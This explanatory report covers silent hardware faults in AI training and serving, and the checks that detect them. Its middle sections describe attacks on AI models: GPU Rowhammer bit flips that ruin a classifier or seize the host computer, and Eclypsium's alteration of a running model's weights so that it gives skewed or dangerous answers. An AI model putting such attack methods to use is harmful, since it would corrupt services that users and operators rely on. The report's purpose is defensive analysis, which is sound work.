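### Spare chips and lost time

Operators measure the effect of interruptions with goodput, the share of computing time that advances the training. In Vashishtha's example, a job fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. Each failure wastes 15 minutes of work on average, and finding the fault and restarting takes another 15. The job loses a sixth of its time, so its goodput is about 83%.

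Lee and colleagues report a goodput of more than 85% for Muse Wonder's main training phase and more than 90% for its reinforcement learning. A job interrupted every 32 minutes would make almost no progress if each interruption still took half an hour. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5.

Large clusters can keep working because they recover quickly. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that when a group of chips fails, Google's training system now pauses for tens of seconds, then continues without that group at about 97% of its normal speed until the group recovers. Previously, the system waited ten minutes or more for healthy replacements.

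Spare chips also help, though they add to the cost. Ironwood, a recent generation of Google's TPUs, groups its chips into cubes of 64. Four training jobs of about 2,000 chips each use 128 cubes and leave 16 as spares, which is 11% of the chips.

Quick recovery and spare chips work well for visible failures, because the system can detect which chip has failed. A chip that silently gives wrong results stays in the job while the spares go unused. On Google's earlier large runs, finding a machine with silent corruption could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many training steps.

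## How much worse is a deliberately chosen bit flip than a random one?

Experiments with random bit flips measure average harm. An attacker who can choose the bit will pick one that does much more harm than average. The gap between the two grows as harmful bits become rarer.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a network labels 80% of photographs correctly, and one in 1,000 of the bits that store its weights is critical. Flipping a critical bit cuts accuracy to 0.1%, and flipping any other bit does nothing. A random flip then lowers accuracy by 0.08 percentage points on average, while a chosen one lowers it by 79.9 points, about 1,000 times as much. If only one bit in a million were critical, the network would look even safer in random tests, but a chosen flip would still cut accuracy to 0.1%.

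Random tests also can't rule out critical bits. If 3,000 random flips all turn out to be harmless, researchers can be 95% confident that no more than about one bit in 1,000 is critical. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so as many as 112 million of them could still be critical. Even after 13 million harmless trials, as many as Sun and colleagues ran in total, there could still be about 26,000 critical bits.

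Choosing the target helps an attacker only if some parts of the network matter more than others. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' example, the output is the average of many neurons. If ten of 10,000 neurons crash, the output falls by 0.001 whichever ten they are.

In real networks, the harm is less evenly spread across the weights. *SANAI* (2026) estimates the damage from attacking each weight of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and finds it concentrated in the top 1% of weights. The weights are whole numbers, so flipping a bit does half as much harm as flipping the next higher one. With 8-bit weights, a random flip would have a 1 in 800 chance of hitting the highest bit of a weight in that top 1%.

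A random flip is more likely to do harm in floating-point formats, because one in 16 flips in a BF16 weight hits the top exponent bit. By the rough figures used earlier for Llama 3.2, a random flip in a 32-bit number changes the model's text about 1.2% of the time. An attacker who could always find a flip that changes the text would succeed about 80 times as often.

Earlier work found the same contrast. *NeuroAttack* (2020) tested two small spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Random flips hurt the networks' performance only when they hit a huge number of weights, but well-targeted flips had a very different effect. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) therefore models random bit errors, which occur when memory runs at low voltage to save energy, separately from those an attacker picks to reduce accuracy.

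Theory that averages over random flips has the same limitation. For instance, *From Arithmetic to Logic* derives the expected squared error caused by random flips in stored weights, but that average doesn't apply when someone chooses which bits to flip.

### Malicious faults need a weakness

In the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, a deliberately chosen bit flip is a malicious external fault. They add that an external fault can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. Here the vulnerability is memory in which one program can disturb another program's bits. It stays dormant in normal use, and the attacker creates the conditions that activate it.

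Once a bit has flipped, the error affects the model's behaviour in the same way whether a particle or a person caused it, and no one can tell which from the weight alone.

The usual calculations for backup copies assume that faults are independent, so they don't hold for deliberate faults. An attacker who can corrupt one copy of a network may be able to corrupt the others in the same way.

### One flip in an image classifier

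*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated such an attack on a graphics card. The attack was a form of Rowhammer, in which a program flips bits in memory that it isn't allowed to change. Researchers had known about Rowhammer in the main memory of ordinary computers for over a decade. The card was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also offer. It uses GDDR6, a type of memory common in graphics cards.

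A single bit flip in the exponent of one weight could cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would also be right about 0.1% of the time.

The attacker's choice of bits was still limited. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the 2025 attack produced 16 flips per gigabyte, or about one bit in 500 million. Even so, the experiment shows that a few reachable bits can be enough to ruin a model. Such damage would be easy to notice, because almost every answer would be wrong.

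An attacker may not need to know the model. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites an earlier Rowhammer study in which a limited number of flips, made without any knowledge of the network, reduced accuracy by up to 99%. Researchers have also found that chosen flips can weaken a language model's safeguards.

The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with ‘catastrophic’ effects* reports that the A6000's built-in defences did not stop the flips. Its error-correcting code stopped them, but the owner had to turn it on, and it slowed machine-learning tasks by up to 10%. In July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction on workstation and data-centre GPUs from several generations. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that nobody was exploiting the weakness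 at the time.

AMD's bulletin on the attack, *GPUHammer* (December 2025), lists the company's products that support GDDR6 and recommends error correction, but doesn't report bit flips on any of them.

### From one wrong weight to the whole machine

Studies published in April 2026 showed that bit flips can do more than damage a model. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that used flips in a GPU's memory to take control of the computer containing it. Both required the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach, to be turned off, as it is by default on the machines concerned. A third attack, GPUBreach, took control even with the IOMMU on.

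An attacker who uses bit flips to take control of the whole computer could then rewrite any number of the model's weights or replace the model. The harm from the original flips would then depend little on how well the network tolerates errors.

Until August 2026, error correction seemed a good defence, because it had stopped both GPUHammer and GPUBreach. *GPUThor* (2026), also from the University of Toronto, showed that this defence could fail.

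| Attack | NVIDIA hardware | Effect shown | Did error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | One flip ruined an image model | Yes |
| GPUBreach (April 2026) | RTX A6000 | Control of the computer | Yes |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Flips on all four cards; control of the computer on the A6000 | No |

With error correction off, GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, depending on the card. Nearly all were isolated flips, which error correction can repair. The tests found 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes and only two cases of three flips. The error-correcting code on these cards can treat three flips as a smaller error and "correct" the data to another wrong value.

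The Hacker News also reports that a day-long test on an A6000 with error correction on produced 11 detected unrecoverable errors and one silent corruption. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until a reset, so the attack could also make a model unavailable.

One silent corruption a day on a single card is about 80,000 times the rate of silent-corruption incidents that Lei and colleagues found in ByteDance's training jobs. The comparison is rough because it rests on a single event on a different kind of GPU. But the attack also set off alarms about every two hours. If the 11 alarms and the one silent corruption came in random order, the chance that the silent corruption came first was one in 12.

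NVIDIA responded with updated guidance. According to OSG (2026), a network of shared computing for research, the company still recommends error correction but no longer considers it sufficient on its own. It also tells owners to turn on and verify IOMMU isolation, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. It recommends data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem.

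NVIDIA says properly configured isolation can block or substantially limit GPUThor's route to the rest of the computer. But GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on, and GPUThor reused GPUBreach's code for taking control, so turning the IOMMU on is not enough to show that a machine is safe.

### Changed answers without a physical fault

In October 2026, CNN reported on a different kind of attack, in which the security firm Eclypsium altered a model's weights in the memory of a running NVIDIA system (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). According to a Turkish account of the research, the altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan (Kalaycı, 2026, *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*). In another demonstration, the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

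These answers are in one respect more worrying than the ruined image classifier's errors, because they are fluent and serve a purpose the attacker chose. None of the random-flip experiments described earlier made a model's output serve a coherent new purpose. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a similar change could make a model write insecure code, but the reports don't describe a demonstration of this.

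The accounts don't describe a physical bit flip or give the number of weights Eclypsium changed, so Eclypsium's results can't be compared directly with GPUHammer's. The attacker needed privileged access to a component that manages the server or its data traffic, and some protections had to be off. The hardware could then write the new weights to memory like any other data. Error correction doesn't protect against this, because the memory computes new check bits to match the altered weights.

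Checking the model file when it loads doesn't help either. Eclypsium calls the problem an "integrity gap" between the file that passed the checks and the weights that produce the answers (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Eclypsium said other companies' hardware could have the same problem. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this attack (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*). The two positions are compatible because the attack worked with some protections off.

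### What this means for large AI services

The GPU Rowhammer attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the model, which someone who only sends messages to a chatbot normally can't do. The risk is greater in a cloud where several customers share a GPU, or on a shared research system where users submit their own programs. Running the model on dedicated machines largely prevents these attacks, unless an insider or malicious software gains access to them.

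The successful attacks described here all used cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100 GPUs that trained Llama 3 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). These results therefore don't establish whether the GPUs in the largest training clusters are vulnerable. The evidence also covers only some GDDR6 cards. OSG notes that its network has included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which use GDDR6 but which NVIDIA hasn't confirmed as vulnerable.

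A large service also runs many copies of its model, and a flip in memory damages only one of them. To change most users' answers, an attacker would have to corrupt many copies or alter the file they all load from. For a service on dedicated machines, privileged access to the servers is probably a bigger concern than Rowhammer, because one set of stolen credentials or one misconfigured protection could expose many machines.

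## Which checks stop the chain, and what gets past them?

No single check covers the whole path from a damaged circuit to a changed model. Each one works at a particular point and misses different problems from the others.

| Check | What it acts on | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing chips | Dormant faults | Faults that the test doesn't activate |
| Error-correcting codes | Errors in stored data | Errors in calculations |
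| Checksums | Errors in matrix products | Errors hidden by rounding, and errors in most other operations |
| Repeated execution | Errors in any operation | Errors that come out the same both times |
| Range limits | Extreme activation values | Wrong values of ordinary size |
| Monitoring of loss and gradients | Effects on training | Damage that leaves these measures looking normal |

### Testing chips before and during service

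Testing lets a provider remove a chip before its dormant fault does any harm. Ma and colleagues describe how the cloud provider that lent them defective machines tests its fleet. After the manufacturer's tests, the provider stresses each new machine's arithmetic units and the links between its chips. It then trains a small language model on the machine and compares the results with known correct values. It tests the machine again whenever a customer returns it. But a customer training a large model may keep a machine for months, and a fault that develops in that time can corrupt the training before the next test.

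Testing also takes machines away from useful work. Lei and colleagues report that vendor diagnostics find about 70% of silently corrupting GPUs and can take more than eight hours to identify one. Testing every GPU for eight hours a week would use almost 5% of a cluster's time. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests find less than 40% of such GPUs, though the two figures may cover different tests.

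Running the same test for longer may not help, because some faults produce errors only with particular numbers. Lei and colleagues scaled the inputs of a faulty matrix multiplication up and down, and errors appeared only in certain ranges. Zheng and colleagues therefore test suspect GPUs by rerunning the training job that went wrong, with the same weights and data. Offline tests based on real workloads exposed ten of their 23 defective GPUs. The other 13 first caused problems during live training.

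### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code can detect changes to a stored number, but not a number that was already wrong when it was stored. The common code needs 12.5% more storage. Altenbernd and colleagues also list unprotected communication paths and words with three or more flipped bits as gaps.

Training programs can also check for faults by comparing the copies of the model on different chips. Altenbernd and colleagues cite an earlier recommendation to compare checksums of the weights and of the optimiser's running averages. This detects a change in one copy that the others don't share, but it misses a wrong gradient, because averaging spreads the error to every copy.

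### A checksum on a matrix product

For a matrix product, a program can work out what each row and column of the result should add up to without computing the result itself. Take this product:

[[1, 2], [3, 4]] × [[5, 6], [7, 8]] = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying the first matrix by these two sums gives the row sums of the correct result:

- 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
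- 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these by the second matrix gives the column sums:

- 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62
- 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

Now suppose a faulty multiplier turns the 22 into 23.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | **23** | **42** | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 | 93 |
| Actual column sum | 62 | **73** | | |
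| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 1 and column 2 fail, so the wrong number is where they cross. Both sums are too high by 1, so the program subtracts 1 and gets 22 back.

The check needs little arithmetic. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and computing the expected sums takes 2n² more, or about 0.05% for n = 4,096. The total overhead is higher because the program also has to read the matrices and add up their rows and columns.

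The check can miss several errors at once if they cancel out in the sums. If the result were [[20, 21], [42, 51]], all four numbers would be wrong but every row and column sum would still be right. The check also misses errors in the inputs. If the 2 in the first matrix had changed to 3 before the multiplication, the program would use 3 to compute both the product and the expected sums, so the sums would match.

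### Rounding and non-linear steps

Any mismatch between whole numbers means an error, but floating-point numbers can also mismatch because of rounding. BF16, for example, stores 1,001 as 1,000. If a row contains 100 results of 1,001, the stored values add up to 100,000 instead of 100,100, although nothing is broken. A program that accepts a difference of 100 to allow for rounding will also accept a real error of 50.

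Ma and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried checksums on their defective machines. The usual limit on rounding error applies when the number of products in each sum, multiplied by the format's relative precision, is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the figure is about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16. In BF16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines, so they used FP32 instead.

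The FP32 check raised frequent alarms on only one defective machine and few or none on the others. Ma and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- The errors may have been too rare or too small to exceed the tolerance for rounding.
- The extra work of computing checksums kept the chips less busy, which may have made the faults less active.
- The errors may have occurred outside matrix multiplication, where the check didn't look.

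Alternatively, FP32 and BF16 arithmetic may use different circuits, so changing the format may have avoided some of the defects. The experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations. A simple checksum was unreliable on these machines, but other kinds might not be.

Checksums also depend on linearity, which means that adding numbers before an operation gives the same total as adding them afterwards. Matrix multiplication is linear, but ReLU isn't. ReLU turns 3 and −2 into 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but it gives 1 when applied to 3 + (−2). Altenbernd and colleagues conclude that checksums usually protect only a limited part of training.

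ByteDance's AEGIS system reduces both problems. GPUs usually multiply BF16 numbers but add up the products in FP32, so AEGIS computes its checksums from the FP32 sums before the GPU rounds them. In a test with injected bit flips, this made errors that BF16 rounding had hidden easy to see. AEGIS also checks attention, even though attention includes the non-linear softmax. Because the softmax's outputs add up to 1, certain sums of gradients must be the same before and after one step of the backward pass, and AEGIS checks that they are.

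AEGIS confirms a mismatch by saving the numbers it needs and repeating the suspicious part of the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. The whole system slowed training by 0.86% on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. It limits the slowdown partly by checking only a random sample of some operations, so it can miss an error in an operation outside the sample.

### Doing the work twice

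Repeating a calculation and comparing the results works for any operation, linear or not, but repeating everything roughly doubles the work. Many training programs already repeat some calculations, because they save memory by discarding activation values after the forward pass and computing them again for the backward pass. AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each version. SpareTrain, a 2026 system that Xia and colleagues describe briefly, duplicates the full computation but reduces the overhead by reusing this recomputation and using idle GPU time.

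A fingerprint can miss some patterns of errors. AEGIS computes its fingerprint with XOR, which records whether the number of values with a 1 in each bit position is odd or even. A single bit flip changes the fingerprint, but flipping the same bit in two values leaves it unchanged. Damaged circuits can cause such errors because they can flip the same bit in several values. Xia and colleagues add a second fingerprint that also depends on each value's position.

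A more serious weakness of repetition on the same chip is that it can miss a permanent fault that always gives the same wrong result. If the multiplier with the stuck wire computes 0.75 × 0.5 twice, it gives 1.5 both times, so the results agree and the check passes. Repetition catches a transient fault, or a permanent one that causes errors irregularly.

Lei and colleagues at ByteDance report that none of the faults they found produced errors consistently, even when the same program ran again. This may partly reflect how AEGIS confirms faults. It seems to repeat suspicious calculations on the same GPU, because it relies on weights already in that GPU's memory, so it would have trouble confirming a fault that always gives the same wrong result. A separate warning partly fills this gap by flagging GPUs whose checksum mismatches are far larger, for example a million times larger, than those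 of other GPUs doing the same kind of work.

Repeating the work on a different chip is a better check. Ma and colleagues propose adding one extra copy of the model to a data-parallel run. At each step, the extra copy repeats the work of one of the others, and the program compares their gradients. With 1,000 copies, this adds only 0.1% to the hardware, but it checks each copy just once in 1,000 steps. If a chip makes an error once in 1,000 steps, the extra copy will catch one of its errors about once in a million steps. This method is therefore much better at finding chips that fail often than chips that fail rarely.

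### Range limits and checks for models in use

Range limits stop extreme activation values from spreading. The program records each layer's normal range during fault-free runs, then replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit or with zero. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a simple limit could have caught most of the wrong activation values that changed AlexNet's labels.

A limit doesn't catch wrong values of ordinary size. It probably wouldn't have helped the road-sign network, where the stuck wire changed an activation value from 0.875 to 2. Limits must also allow the very large activation values that some language models depend on. NaN needs a separate test, because comparing it with any limit gives "false".

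Dr. DNA, a 2024 method, checks the distribution of activation values instead of comparing each one with a fixed range. Ma and colleagues report that it detects silent corruption with high precision. Altenbernd and colleagues say that it limits the damage by clipping values and correcting them statistically.

Matrix checksums also work during inference, and Ma and colleagues cite studies that use them there, including in image models. But inference has no backward pass to repeat earlier work, so that repetition can't serve as a check. An operator can send every chip the same prompts and compare the outputs with known ones, much as the cloud provider does with its small training run. This test requires serving software that gives reproducible results and finds only the faults that those prompts activate.

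### The NaN check

Many training programs check whether the loss is NaN or infinite. If it is, the program skips the update and halves the loss scale, a factor that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. Tyagi and colleagues trained models on simulated faulty GPUs with and without this check, and found that how much it helped depended on the number format.

| Format | Effect of the check | What remained |
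|---|---|---|
| FP16 | Turned many crashes into brief spikes in the loss | Some models finished with far higher perplexity than normal |
| BF16 | Reduced both crashes and lasting damage | Some crashes and damaged models |
| FP8 | Mainly prevented crashes | Runs still either crashed or finished with a nearly normal model |

Among runs that finished, perplexity was up to about 600% above normal in FP16 and up to about 400% above normal in BF16. In FP16, the check made such extreme results less common but didn't eliminate them. The check can't detect silent degradation or gradual drift because neither turns the loss into NaN.

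Only about 1% of the wrong values in the gate-level simulation by Tung and colleagues were NaN or infinity. The NaN check may catch a larger share of faults, because a single NaN among thousands of wrong values can make the loss NaN. But most of the incidents that AEGIS found in production had not triggered this kind of alarm, so training programs shouldn't rely on the NaN check alone.

### Watching the loss and the size of updates

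Engineers also look for sudden jumps in the loss. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) reports occasional loss spikes that the developers traced to silent corruption on a single GPU.

Finding the cause can take much longer than noticing the spike. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 37 interruptions from numerical problems, such as NaNs or silent corruption that showed up when engineers evaluated the model. All 37 came from seven machines, but each investigation took several hours to several days. For some other kinds of hardware failure, software found and removed the faulty server automatically.

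Altenbernd and colleagues tried to catch harmful errors before they affect the loss. Their detector measures the average size of the weight changes at each training step and raises an alarm if that average jumps, especially if the gradient norm jumps too. After an alarm, the program repeats the step. They tested the method with faults in the backward pass, averaging one every 100 steps.

| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults, detection and repetition |
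|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Detection slowed training by about 1%. Repeating one step takes much less computing time than returning to an old checkpoint. However, the researchers switched the fault off while the program repeated the step. On a chip with a permanent fault, the second attempt could be wrong too.

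### TrainSDC

Xia and colleagues designed TrainSDC around their finding that errors in different parts of a network behave differently. It has three parts:

- It computes attention's queries and keys twice, because errors there can do lasting damage without visibly affecting the loss.
- In a few layers, it measures how much each residual addition changes the average size of the values. It raises an alarm if one GPU's result differs sharply from those of the others.
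- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which makes all the gradients larger, and divides the gradients by the same number before updating the weights.

The third part reduces the harm from bit flips without detecting them. For example, multiplying a gradient of 0.000001 by 2¹⁵ gives about 0.033. Flipping exponent bit 4 then makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which usually does less harm than making it 65,536 times larger, as the same flip would have done before the multiplication.

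TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% on a Llama model with about a billion weights and by 6.76% on a smaller Qwen model. Xia and colleagues compared it with other methods while injecting a fault at almost every step. These are the results for the Llama model:

| Method | Slowdown | Rise in perplexity, 10 wrong numbers per fault | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 wrong numbers per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
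| No protection | None | 4.04 | Training failed |
| Loss-spike check | About 0% | 4.03 | 27.60 |
| NaN and infinity check | About 0% | 4.04 | 28.60 |
| ATTNChecker (checksums in attention) | 7.65% | 4.07 | 25.40 |
| Detector by Altenbernd and colleagues | 12.10% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | About 0 | 0.17 |

The simplest checks kept training from failing but did almost nothing about small errors. The detector by Altenbernd and colleagues slowed training much more here than in their tests. One likely reason is that it does a fixed amount of work per weight update, and each update in their tests used about ten times as many text sequences, so the detector's work was a smaller share of the total.

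TrainSDC still missed many errors. Across three fault sizes, its forward-pass checks caught 71% of faults in the Llama model and 63% in the Qwen model. They caught every fault in the queries and keys, but missed as many faults in the attention scores when 100,000 numbers were wrong as when ten were. TrainSDC raised only one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. As in the study by Altenbernd and colleagues, the program repeated flagged steps with the fault switched off, so the results apply to transient faults.

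### Reproducible execution

Comparing two runs is useful only if healthy chips give identical results, and normally they don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In FP32, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU adds numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. A failed network card can also change the order in which chips combine their gradients.

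Reproducible execution, also called deterministic training, fixes this order. The program still makes random choices, such as how to shuffle its examples, but it can repeat them in another run. If two runs with the same weights, data and software then differ by even one bit, the most likely cause is the hardware. Without reproducible execution, a small error in one run looks like ordinary rounding.

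Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic and ordinary training differed in speed by less than 0.01%, while debugging time fell by 70%. The main drawback was the engineering work, since they had to turn off automatic tuning, make communication happen in a fixed order, and rewrite operations whose results depended on the timing of parallel threads. Other training systems may slow down more if they lack equally fast deterministic versions of these operations.

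### Finding the defective chip

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) presents ByteRobust, which finds faulty machines by dividing the cluster into groups in two different ways and rerunning the job on each group. With 16 machines in a 4 × 4 grid, for example, it could rerun the job on each row and then on each column. If row 2 and column 3 give wrong results, the machine where they cross is probably the faulty one, as failed row and column sums locate a wrong number in a matrix.

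This requires the fault to show up in both rounds. If it appears in only one rerun in ten, it will appear in both rounds about once in 100 attempts. Zheng and colleagues estimate that when a fault visibly affects the loss in 1% of steps, a standard rerun method needs 2.9% of the computation of a full training run. When the fault affects 0.01% of steps, the method needs almost as much computation as three full training runs.

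Their own system, SDCHunter, looks for differences in intermediate results instead of waiting for the loss to change. It first splits the cluster into two halves that process the same data and compares the results passed between stages of the model. This slows the job by about 3% and identifies a faulty group of GPUs within hours. Training can then resume without that group while engineers compare it with a healthy one to find the faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues report that the final confirmation takes less than an hour.

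SDCHunter doesn't check every operation across the whole cluster because that would be too slow. Computing a checksum after each GPU operation made a run take almost eight times as long. Detailed checks can also hide the fault by changing when operations run. On two defective GPUs, errors became less frequent under close monitoring, and NaNs appeared for the first time.

Engineers can't simply repeat a large job on a few GPUs. Zheng and colleagues compared healthy runs on 64 and 128 GPUs and found a larger difference in loss than a defective GPU caused, because the software had divided and combined the calculations differently. SDCHunter therefore divides the model as in the original job and changes only the number of copies.

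## What can be promised about a network's behaviour on hardware that may fail?

Nobody expects a neural network to be right every time, so one wrong label doesn't mean that a road-sign network that labelled 98% of photographs correctly in tests has stopped working as intended. Avižienis and colleagues call each departure from correct service a service failure, but speak of a dependability failure only when service failures become too frequent or too severe. Anyone making a promise about a network therefore has to state how frequent and how severe its failures may be, and also which classes of faults and conditions of use the promise covers.

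Ordinary software usually has a written specification to check it against. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), points out that in machine learning, training data and a loss function take the place of that specification. No document gives the right answer for an unlabelled photograph.

### Four ways to count a failure

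Researchers judge a fault's effect by at least four measures: whether any bit of the result differs, whether the answer changes, whether accuracy falls, and whether harm becomes possible. The same fault can matter by one measure and not by another.

| Effect of the fault | Any bit differs | Answer changes | Accuracy falls | Harm becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "bus" changes slightly | Yes | No | No | No |
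| "Bus" becomes "cab" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Bus" becomes "albatross" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong "cab" becomes "bus" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A wrong "cab" becomes "albatross" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The car brakes for a cab much as it does for a bus, but it may not brake for an albatross.

Comparing bits helps to find defective chips but is a poor guide to what users experience. *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (Omland, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fault that only ever flips the lowest bit of an FP32 result. This changes the result by about one part in 8 million, which would not count as a failure in most programs.

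Accuracy doesn't show changes that cancel out. If a fault spoils 30 answers in 1,000 and corrects 30 others, accuracy stays the same although 60 answers have changed. Accuracy also gives every wrong answer the same weight, so it doesn't reflect the change from "cab" to "albatross" in the last row.

### Are hardware-induced wrong answers more dangerous?

The bus example comes from *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022), which compared networks' ordinary wrong answers with those caused by hardware faults. The researchers grouped the labels of two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, by how a self-driving car should react. People, vehicles, large animals and large outdoor objects went into groups that require different reactions, while household objects, small animals and the like went into a category the car can mostly ignore. By this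 measure, mistaking a boy for a girl was harmless, but mistaking a boy for a car or a flower was safety-critical.

They then flipped one random bit in the output of one layer, 3,000 times for each network and each type of image (those it normally got right and those it got wrong). Most flips changed nothing. When the label did change, the new one was often unrelated to the old, as when "man" became "mushroom". Misclassifications were 2.3 times as likely to be safety-critical with faults as without them on CIFAR-100, and 4.1 times as likely on ImageNet.

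These ratios compare shares of misclassifications, so they don't show that faults cause more dangerous misclassifications in total. The paper's averages give a rough comparison:

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Images misclassified without a fault | 25% | 24% |
| Share of these that are safety-critical | 6% | 16% |
| **Safety-critical, as a share of all images** | **1.6%** | **3.9%** |
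| Labels changed when every run has one bit flip | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Share of these that are safety-critical | 26% | 37% |
| **Safety-critical, as a share of all runs** | **0.5%** | **0.5%** |

Even with a bit flip in every run, faults would cause fewer dangerous misclassifications than the networks make on their own, and in service almost no run has a fault. The study does support the claim that a changed label is more likely to be dangerous if a fault caused it. Laskar and colleagues expect hardware faults to weigh even more in this comparison as networks become more accurate.

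Their sorting of labels is also debatable. They count mistaking a flower for a boy as merely overcautious, but a car that brakes suddenly for a flower may be hit from behind. They tested only single random bit flips in layer outputs, so the results don't cover damaged weights or permanently defective circuits.

### One broken server in 10,000

If models are wrong far more often than hardware faults change their answers, the faults are usually negligible for the average answer. But they affect some users more than others.

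Suppose a service runs on 10,000 servers and gives wrong answers to 1% of questions. One server develops a fault that makes another 50% of its answers wrong. The overall error rate rises by 50% / 10,000, or 0.005 percentage points, to 1.005%. Even if the operator knew the normal rate exactly, it would take about 15 million graded answers to distinguish this rise from chance. But anyone whose conversation stays on that server gets wrong answers about half the time. If the service handles a million conversations a day, this would affect about 100 people a day.

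Testing each server separately makes the fault obvious. On 20 questions, a healthy server gets 0.2 wrong on average and the broken one about ten. An operator who investigates every server with at least five wrong answers will catch the broken one more than 99% of the time, and will investigate a healthy one only about once in 70 rounds of testing the whole fleet. A round takes 200,000 questions, far fewer than 15 million, but the questions must activate the fault.

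A model's ordinary weaknesses and hardware faults also need different treatment. The weaknesses are the same on every healthy server, so developers can measure them before release and warn users about them. A hardware fault may appear on one machine months later, and after that the measurements no longer describe that machine's behaviour.

### Numerical targets for cars

Car makers already have to set limits on hardware failures. The main standard, ISO 26262, covers safety-related electronics in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and its hardware part is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) separates random faults from systematic ones, as Khlaaf does. A better process can remove systematic faults, but random hardware faults will always occur, so designers have to detect them and limit their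 effects.

The targets depend on how dangerous a failure would be, and are graded by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest.

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | at most 100 |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | at most 100 |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | at most 10 |

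The single-point fault metric limits how many faults can cause danger on their own without a safety mechanism catching them. If a system's safety-related hardware has 400 faults per billion hours, ASIL D allows at most four of this kind.

The latent-fault metric covers faults that do no harm until a second fault occurs, and that neither the car nor the driver notices. A broken checking circuit is a typical case, because the car drives normally until the circuit it should be checking also fails. Of the other 396 faults, at most about 40 may be latent. (The standard's "latent fault" is not the same thing as a latent error.)

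The last column is a limit on the rate of dangerous failures from random hardware faults. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine) describes this rate as a calculated estimate, so a manufacturer doesn't have to observe billions of hours of driving. The chipmaker Infineon reproduces the figures as a "possible source" for targets, so targets may also be derived in other ways.

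According to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018), the current edition defines the rate as an average over the system's operational lifetime. This average can hide a rise in the failure rate as the system wears out. For example, a system with one dangerous failure per billion hours for its first 9,000 hours and 91 per billion for its last 1,000 would just meet the ASIL D limit.

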